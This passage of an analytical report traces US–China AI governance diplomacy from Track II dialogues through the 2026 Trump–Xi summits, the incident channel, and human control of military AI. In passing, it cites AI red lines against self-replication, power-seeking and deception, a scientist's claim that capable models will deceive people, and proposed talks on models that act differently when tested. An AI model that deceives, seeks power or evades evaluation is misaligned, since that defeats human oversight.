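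The AI texts China accepted without a US president may be more useful to Washington than they appear, because they show what Chinese officials already have permission to say. An American negotiator who asks Beijing to discuss loss of control can point out that China accepted the substance of that concern at Bletchley in 2023. This avoids an argument about whether the danger is a Western invention, though the Chinese side still treated the danger as academic in Geneva.

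China can accept commitments on AI without a US president. The claim that summits are the only route holds up better for commitments to the United States specifically, because all the publicly known ones have come from summits or from talks that a summit set in motion.

### How the unofficial talks work

Scholars, technologists and former officials have tried to prepare such commitments in Track II talks, where they do not represent their governments. The longest-running US–China series on AI and security brings together the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds since October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the teams have stayed fairly constant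 and have met in third countries, or online during the pandemic.

Much of their work has been on vocabulary. Each side found early on that it could not tell exactly what the other meant by basic terms. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and they had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25, according to CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report*. They published a glossary in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them (CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025).

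Nine definitions is not much for a two-day meeting, and the participants don't claim that the two sides now agree on them. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the point was "understanding why we define things differently". The two governments still had the same problem at Geneva, even though the experts had by then been working on such terms for years.

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, says in his podcast with Ryan Hass that it is useful because experts have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, and serving officials rarely do. Experts can also try out ideas while both governments keep "total deniability", so either can ignore a failed proposal or adopt a good one as its own. Hass and Edelman say progress comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Edelman accepts that experts cannot claim better access than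 officials.

Deniability also makes the results hard to trace, as with the Lima wording. A government that adopts an expert's idea need not say where it came from, and the experts have an interest in believing the idea was theirs.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to sign a public statement. The first meeting was in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, 24 experts signed, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. British government officials also signed, so the meeting was closer to Track 1.5, in which some participants are still in office.

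The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS), which scientists signed in Beijing, proposed five "red lines" for AI: systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The statement compared the task to that of the Cold War, when scientific and government coordination helped prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

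In Venice that September, they spent three days working on how to stop anyone from crossing the lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system would not cross them. According to the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS), an international body could later set standards, and countries might close their markets to those that did not comply. These proposals are far more demanding than any text on AI that Beijing or Washington has accepted from the other.

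The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that pursue the wrong goals (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). At their fifth meeting, in London, they discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*). Criminals and terrorists pose these threats as much as governments do. Edelman reports hearing the same worries from Chinese contacts. Rival governments can discuss such threats more easily than limits on their own laboratories.

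### How experts reach officials

Experts sometimes take their conclusions directly to officials. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, and no US–China summit text contains a comparable list. The Brookings group also publishes its work with governments in mind. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* offered its findings a month before the Geneva talks, and members of the group's two delegations wrote the papers in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

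China's AI experts are often close to being officials themselves. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped draft the declaration with France, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*. Zeng also helps lead China's AI safety institute, as do Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan, who both signed the Beijing red lines. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that warns of extinction risks from AI, quotes Yao as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and deception was one of the five red lines. An idea from an unofficial meeting can reach a Chinese government text if someone who was there later helps draft it, and the French declaration shows that Beijing does let scientists help draft such texts.

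Other examples are less certain. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the dialogue, proposed stronger channels for communicating about major AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed to set up such a channel. But Xi and Wang Yi had reportedly shown interest in an emergency line as early as 2023, and most diplomats would think of a hotline first.

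Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao made a more original proposal in the same Tsinghua collection. He wrote that China and the United States could extend human control beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems that deter an enemy. Nobody had defined those systems, so Track II groups could start working on a definition. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and suggested that the two sides divide the chain of decisions into steps and look for a limit on AI at each one. Those limits could cover early warning and advice, which the Lima sentence does not address.

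China-US Focus said the multilateral forums and the Track II talks laid an "important foundation" for the official dialogue in Geneva, though the two sides still arrived with different agendas. CISS also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025 (CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

In October 2026, two weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington, experts proposed details for an agreement the leaders had already announced. At a Brookings event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested that the two governments start with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each side must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and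 on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither country would have to accept a binding limit in return.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not the right model and that he preferred standards and guidelines. He argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for an arms control negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander had reached a similar view in July, and they would also keep open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

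Chan, whose institution runs the Track II dialogue, did not present it as a substitute for official talks. He said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China". Experts have not shown that they can secure that approval, but they can have a proposal ready for when it comes and keep working when official talks stop, as happened in 2025.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The British government is trying to bring the United States and China into a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be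 able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

Under the compact, China would commit to more than it did at Bletchley in 2023, when governments only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency". Having outside experts check a Chinese company's most advanced model would be a much bigger step, although the guardrail doesn't require the experts to be foreign. None of the four guardrails covers military AI, the subject on which China has most often refused commitments.

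Washington may be the harder government to persuade. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House official who said, ahead of the G20 summit in Miami in December, that the United States would press members not to create new oversight bodies. The compact Burnham described doesn't necessarily need a new body, and Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of possible standards before the summit. Britain's first task would be to secure agreement on technical standards, according to a Politico analysis relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

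Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. Its record is mixed, since it hosted the Bletchley summit but did not sign the Paris statement, which China did. Burnham has admitted that finding controls both the US and China accept will not be easy, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which relays The Economist. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both countries. Without them, Britain could still reach an agreement with willing countries, but the result might resemble the A Coruña document. Delay would also matter within Britain, because the government has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

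G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Premier Li Qiang attended the G20 in Xi's place in 2023 and 2025. If Li did so again in Manchester and accepted independent checks on Chinese developers, China would have made a more specific promise than anything it accepted at Bletchley or Woodside.

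## From Busan to Washington, January 2025 to September 2026

China and the United States held no publicly known official talks on AI risks in the first 20 months of Trump's second term. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks planned for September and noted that they would be the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

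According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, many people had expected Trump to restart the safety talks, but his administration stayed lukewarm, and its AI negotiations with Beijing during the gap centred on chip export controls and computing power. This makes the gap weak evidence about Xi's authority, since few people in Washington would have asked for a promise even from a Chinese official with full power to make one.

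### One item on a list in Busan

On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, for the first time since Trump's return to office. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and wanted "the competent departments" to strengthen their exchanges. The ministry presented this as Xi's own view. In describing what the two presidents had agreed, it mentioned the economy, trade, energy and "other fields". In *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2025), Trump began with farm exports and thanked Xi for having "authorized" China to buy soybeans and sorghum.

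Busan therefore gave officials no joint mandate on AI. It may still have helped inside China, where a ministry that wanted to contact the Americans about AI could now quote Xi. But Xi had not named a department, and he had mentioned AI in the same sentence as phone scams and epidemics.

Interest grew over the following months. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the governments to revive their AI talks, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. In the United States, new models had made the danger easier to see. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning that attackers could use AI against American banks.

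Shortly before the Beijing summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular AI talks. Bessent was leading the discussions for Washington, and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had so far taken part for Beijing, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The talks might cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* relayed that the governments had not yet decided whether to put AI on the presidents' agenda.

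So officials could explore AI talks without any publicly known joint instruction. But they were discussing whether to hold a dialogue, and neither government committed to one until the presidents had met.

### An agreement missing from the readouts

Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing on 14 May 2026 and met again the next morning at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound. They agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but neither government included this in its main account of the summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not mention AI in its readouts of the two meetings, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting with U.S. President* (2026), or in the summary of results that China Daily (2026) published on 15 May.

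The American fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (White House, 2026), also omits the AI talks, which Bessent had counted among the three most important achievements of the visit, alongside trade and investment. It covers the other two, listing 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

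The public first heard about the AI agreement in television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less definite. Asked about guardrails on Fox News, he said he and Xi had discussed them, but that they were hard to impose "when we are competing with each other". He added that "we want to have some guardrails".

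China's Foreign Ministry made the first formal announcement on 19 May, only in response to a reporter's question. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) treated his statement as confirmation of what Bessent had already said. The White House had still not announced the dialogue.

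Neither government has explained the omission. The most likely reason is that they had agreed on little beyond holding talks and had not settled the agenda, the delegations or a date. Trump's mixed feelings about guardrails may also have made the agreement awkward for his staff to publicize. Because both governments' main readouts can omit an important commitment, outsiders who rely on them will undercount what the leaders have agreed.

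MacCarthy and Schonander called the dialogue a significant outcome that had received too little attention. It ended the freeze, but as a promise it went no further than the one made at Woodside.

The two sides also described the purpose differently. Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. That is a hard subject for Beijing because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't later keep them from criminals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted the case for cooperation against cyberattacks and loss of control, but wrote during the summit that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She also said China would not be "folded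 passively" into rules the United States had drawn up alone.

### Four months of preparation

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin. By late July the governments had decided to hold them in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, but had not chosen the place, agenda or participants. One Reuters source said China would spend the next month deciding which ministries' officials to send.

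Xi's approval evidently settled that there would be talks and left the ministries to work out the rest. Each of the six institutions China had sent to Geneva would have had reason to want a seat at the next meeting. The delay may also have been unrelated to AI, since a September date let officials prepare the talks and the state visit together.

Reuters' sources said Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions this time. That looks like a change of approach, since the Chinese side had turned to chip controls in Geneva, but technical talks would also spare China from making promises. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

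The preparations continued despite several disputes. Before the May summit, the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI tool with Chinese founders. In July the US government was considering whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Vice Premier He Lifeng complained to Bessent about new trade curbs in a video call that month, according to Global Times. Xi used the Shanghai AI conference to present China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and to criticise countries that put their own security above others'. At the same time, Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, which suggests they shared some of Bessent's concern about who could obtain such models.

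In 2024, similar disputes had helped prevent a second round of talks. One difference in 2026 was that Trump and Xi planned to meet again in September and perhaps twice more before the end of the year. An official who cancelled the AI talks would therefore have risked spoiling the next summit.

The talks took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, four days before the presidents were due to meet. He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

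Speaking to reporters that night at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Newsday's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him. By 22 September he was saying that a framework for the dialogue was on paper, according to *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), a blog post relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency. He had said the week before that the talks would cover both open-weight and closed models.

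A report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the trade discussions and then gave AI one sentence, saying that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". The Commerce Ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which was then in its eighth round. That was accurate, but it excluded the earlier AI talks in Geneva.

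### What the trade channel changed

A director-general from the Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. In New York, it was led by Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member who had sat beside Xi in Busan and Beijing. He could report to Xi more directly and had more influence with other ministries. Bessent also outranked the American officials who had gone to Geneva. If the Geneva talks had suffered because the delegates were too junior to agree to anything, the trade channel was an improvement.

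The trade talks also gave officials a reason to keep meeting, which the Geneva delegations had lacked. The trade teams had tariffs to negotiate and a truce due to expire on 10 November, and AI would come up whenever they met as long as it was on their agenda.

But they could not give AI their full attention, because the same weekend of talks also covered tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the truce. Xinhua named no AI specialist among the participants. The Treasury is well suited to deal with worries about attacks on banks, but less obviously suited to questions about models that escape human control or advise on nuclear weapons.

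The larger risk was that AI safety would become tied to trade. In 2024 the Biden administration had tried to keep China's complaints about chips in the economic channels and AI safety in a separate one. The Trump administration put AI safety into an economic channel, where the officials discussing an incident line were also responsible for trade restrictions. Either side could now offer help on AI in return for lower tariffs, or withhold it during a trade dispute. There is no public evidence that either side did so in New York, but a collapse of the truce would threaten the AI talks more directly than it would have when diplomats ran them.

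Some American critics would welcome more linkage. Before the May summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommended a narrow dialogue and "maximum pressure" through export controls, which he thought was the only way to change Beijing's calculations. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Washington won no safety commitment despite the controls. McGuire could answer that the pressure was too weak then, and one meeting can't settle the question.

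China's Foreign Ministry continued to comment on AI. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. He replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance but was willing to keep talking to the United States through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had reported the New York talks as part of the trade mechanism, while the Foreign Ministry described a dialogue between governments. The summit announcements didn't say which Chinese ministry would lead the dialogue.

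### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi held their talks at the White House on Thursday, 24 September. For a day, they appeared to have produced nothing formal on AI. On Friday, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without an AI agreement, although before the talks American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

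Late that night the White House published its fact sheet announcing the SI Dialogue and the incident channel, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed on Saturday with nearly the same content.

The texts match much more closely than those from Woodside. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and both refer to a "next" exchange or round. The governments apparently counted New York as the first, so officials had held the dialogue's first meeting before their presidents established it.

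The best-known difference is the name. Trump wanted all US documents to say "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House reported that Xi agreed to the new term. If he did, his officials didn't treat the agreement as an instruction, since Guo was still saying "AI" after the summit. This is a small matter, but it shows why an American account of what Xi accepted is poor evidence of what Chinese institutions will do.

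The dates also differ slightly, since an October meeting would have fit the American "by November" but not the Chinese "in November". The Korea Times thought the American wording pointed to the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, which would have made the next exchange in the dialogue part of another summit.

The incident channel changed more between New York and the final announcements.

| | Bessent, 20 September | White House, 25 September | Xinhua, 26 September |
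|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Notification mechanism" | "Bilateral communication channel" | "Communication channel" |
| What it covers | AI incidents that could affect national security | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| Status | An American proposal | Agreed | Agreed |

A notification mechanism suggests that each government should tell the other when something goes wrong, while a communication channel only makes it possible to do so. The final wording also dropped the reference to national security, so it could cover anything from a runaway model to a fault in a chatbot. Officials may have just chosen a more familiar phrase, but if the change was deliberate, China accepted the channel without a duty to use it. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group had already called the "AI risk notification mechanism" an initial outcome of the New York talks, and said it set a precedent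 that other countries might follow.

The presidents also addressed the risk of accidents between their armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and strengthening crisis communications between their militaries. This work was separate from the AI channel, but the two could overlap. Xiao Qian had warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The published texts do not specify whether an officer should use the military channel or the AI channel if, for example, a faulty AI system disabled a radar station.

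### Human control and American reluctance

In Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump had also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

Xi conceded little with this position, because human control was already Chinese policy and he had accepted it for nuclear weapons in Lima. Neither government mentioned the principle in its announcement of the dialogue. It isn't known whether the Chinese side proposed including it and met resistance, or whether Xi was content to say it in a speech. Because Trump was sceptical of limits, Xi could sound more responsible than his host without accepting any new limits.

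In 2024 the Chinese delegation had treated the worst dangers as academic. By September 2026 the American president was playing them down, while his treasury secretary proposed a system for reporting incidents. This complicates a common American picture of the talks, in which Washington asks for safety and Beijing holds back. Bessent could reconcile his proposal with the president's view because reporting incidents doesn't slow any company down. He would find it much harder to negotiate a limit on what American companies may build.

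### Process and substance

Many observers thought the Washington summit achieved little. The report that contrasted the two leaders' remarks on AI also described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported no major breakthroughs and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. The critics have a strong case on AI, because neither government committed to testing a model, sharing a technical finding or refraining from building anything.

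The summit's defenders valued the process itself. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Kelly and colleagues, as the title of their article suggests, wanted the two governments to make a habit of talking before an AI crisis.

The value of that habit depends on repetition. An incident line works only if each government has named the people who will answer it and has some idea of what the other considers a serious incident. Officials could work out both without another presidential decision. As of September 2026, the only completed exchange was the one in New York, on a weekend when the two sides also discussed tariffs.

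### Who was waiting for whom

The order of events in September fits the timing explanation well. Officials negotiated on the 20th and had a framework on paper by the 22nd, and the two governments announced the results after the summit. The same trade teams had done this in May, when Xi told Trump that they had reached "generally balanced and positive outcomes" the day before. However, Bessent described the AI incident proposal to reporters four days early, while Chinese officials published nothing about it until the summit was over. It isn't clear whether China had already agreed to the proposal when Bessent spoke or did so during Xi's visit.

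The authority explanation fits the longer sequence better. The early contacts between Bessent and Liao Min led to a formal dialogue only after Trump and Xi approved one in May. That approval lasted through four months of disputes and preparation, and He Lifeng could hold the first meeting without waiting for the two presidents to meet again. This suggests that Chinese officials need a mandate from Xi but don't need him to be present at each step. Xi might have given the same approval by telephone if Trump had asked for it in 2025.

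Bargaining between AI and trade is harder to rule out now that the same negotiators handle both. The Washington results included better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese coal purchases and a two-month extension of the truce. Nothing published ties any of these to the incident channel. There is better evidence of bargaining over how Washington describes the relationship. In May the White House described it as one of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September it wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", adding a word that Chinese officials often use. Two days after the state visit's results came out, Guo called the AI dialogue integral to that vision. Beijing may have seen the AI talks partly as a way to get Washington to keep describing the relationship in these terms.

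The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) raised the possibility of a larger US concession. After the May summit, the firm thought it unclear whether Washington had effectively committed to continuing a freeze on new tariff increases, new export controls and arms sales to Taiwan. If it had, China was getting something valuable for its cooperation in general, though not specifically for talking about AI. The trade curbs that He Lifeng complained about in July suggest that any such freeze was incomplete.

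All three explanations concern Chinese behaviour, but the American side was also waiting for its leader. Biden's dialogue lapsed when Trump took office and resumed only when Trump was willing to raise the subject with Xi. An expert quoted in the International Bar Association's *US presidency* said that Trump had not thought preparation was necessary for the Beijing summit and wanted to guide the conversation with Xi himself. The Association suggested that more detailed preparation might have won further Chinese commitments, for example on soybeans.

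Bessent did more of the preparation on AI before Washington, and the second summit produced more in writing on the subject than the first. But he still worked for Trump, who had said in May that guardrails don't really work between competitors. Chinese negotiators had to consider whether a promise from Bessent would hold the next time Trump changed his mind, much as American officials had long wondered whether anyone below Xi could speak for China.

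## Shenzhen and military decisions, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told a New York dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group, what he expected from the next round of AI talks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to compare how each checks its most capable models before developers release them, and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI. They had already agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

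This agenda was more specific than the one in September, when the governments had promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits. The testing part resembled the technical exchanges that Matt Sheehan had proposed in October. Testing matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Bessent was also talking about alerts again, although the September announcements had replaced his "notification mechanism" with a "communication channel".

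Chinese state media did not report this agenda. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) reported for Xinhua that Bessent had described a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but they left out testing, human judgement and alerts. The omission may mean little, since they were covering a gala dinner with several speakers. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's own summary of the dialogue didn't list testing or human authority either, so before Shenzhen this was publicly only an American agenda.

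### What each side reported

Trump and Xi met on the afternoon of 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), the official Chinese account in English, reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons or military decisions. Xinhua presented the remarks on AI as Xi's own view, but wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

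Less than an hour later, Xinhua published another English version with "security risks" in place of "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and loss of control, while security means stopping attackers, so officials who rely on translations could prepare to discuss different problems.

Xinhua's Chinese-language readout is fuller. It says Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, while Xi still spoke of AI. Xi said the leading role of head-of-state diplomacy was irreplaceable, but added that communication between the two sides' teams had to keep up. The readout lists Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming among the Chinese officials present. None of the four is a military officer, and the readout again doesn't mention military decisions.

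Bessent made the military understanding public the next day in an interview with CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

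Press reports of the understanding trace back to that interview, and the White House doesn't seem to have published a text of the understanding. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) publicises a Fox News interview from Shenzhen. But Trump appears to have given the Fox interview on the morning of the 19th, Shenzhen time, before his talks with Xi, so it can't be a record of what they agreed.

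So far, only the American side has confirmed that the presidents agreed on anything about AI in military decisions. Xi's broader sentence on human control appears only in what the Chinese side has published. Bessent may have been describing a real exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have read a military meaning into Xi's general remarks about AI.

Bessent's account is more credible because he was also the first to disclose the AI dialogue in May, which China's Foreign Ministry confirmed within days. China is not publicly known to have confirmed the Shenzhen understanding, however, and Bessent had a reason to play up what the meeting achieved. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) judged that the trip had produced few tangible victories, and cited analysts who thought Trump wanted to bolster his standing after his party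 lost control of Congress.

The leaders did agree on one text that day, a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, who joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration has four short points and does not mention AI. The last point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

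That absence is weak evidence against Bessent, because Sullivan had found that Russia opposed language on human control of nuclear weapons. Xi agreed in writing to a dialogue on nuclear risks, even though China had declined further nuclear consultations with the United States in 2024. But the leaders set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

### The "minimum guardrails"

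Some reports said the presidents reached a second agreement on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to "establish" minimum guardrails, but it also quoted a weaker statement Trump made to NBC: "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that "we didn't get into the definition". Reuters reported only that, by Trump's account, he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good.

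The two leaders reportedly think guardrails are a good idea, but they have not agreed to build any. Their reported support also rests on the US account alone, since the Chinese readouts don't use the term. Trump had said something similar after the Beijing summit in May.

Trump still firmly opposed regulation. On the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody defines the minimum. Once officials propose a specific guardrail, such as a compulsory test before a company releases a model, the Americans will have to decide whether the president would consider it robust regulation.

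### Wider than the Lima sentence, but looser

In Lima in 2024, the two governments published matching language about a single decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described would extend to conventional forces, but he gave three descriptions of it in one interview, and they differ in meaning.

| Wording | Who has published it | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
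| Lima, 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Bessent, first version | American side | "Any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans "involved" |
| Bessent, second version | American side | "Major military actions" | SI not "autonomous" |
| Bessent, third version | American side | The launch of a "major military operation" | "A human being involved" |
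| Xi in Shenzhen | Chinese side | AI in general | "Human control" |

The first version covers everything from choosing a target to routing supply trucks. The third covers only the start of a large operation, so an AI system could run the operation once a general had approved it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because someone who is told that a system has fired is arguably involved but has not controlled anything.

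The second version depends on the meaning of "autonomous", on which the two governments may already disagree. China defines the term so narrowly that almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside it.

The varying phrases suggest that Bessent was paraphrasing a conversation rather than reading from an agreed text. Neither government has said who negotiated the understanding, or whether anyone did. The Lima summit produced matching readouts, which Sullivan said followed more than a year of work. The only sign of preparation for Shenzhen is Bessent's remark on 10 November about keeping human judgement in command, which didn't mention the military. The timing explanation therefore has less support for Shenzhen than for Lima. The authority explanation would fit if Xi accepted a principle on the spot, but he may simply not have objected to one.

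### What the definitions would decide

Suppose a warship's captain, expecting trouble, switches the ship's missile defences to automatic. An hour later, the ship's radar picks up six missiles 30 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which gives the crew 100 seconds. AI software decides which objects are threats, assigns an interceptor to each and fires.

Whether this would break the understanding depends first on what it takes to be "involved".

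| Meaning of "involved" | What the crew must do | Effect on the ship's defence |
|---|---|---|
| A person switched the system on and set its rules | Nothing more | Fully automatic fire is allowed |
| A person can watch and stop it | Keep an officer at the console | Automatic fire is allowed, but the officer has well under two minutes to notice a mistake |
| A person approves each launch | Judge six targets, with at most 17 seconds for each | Some missiles may get through |

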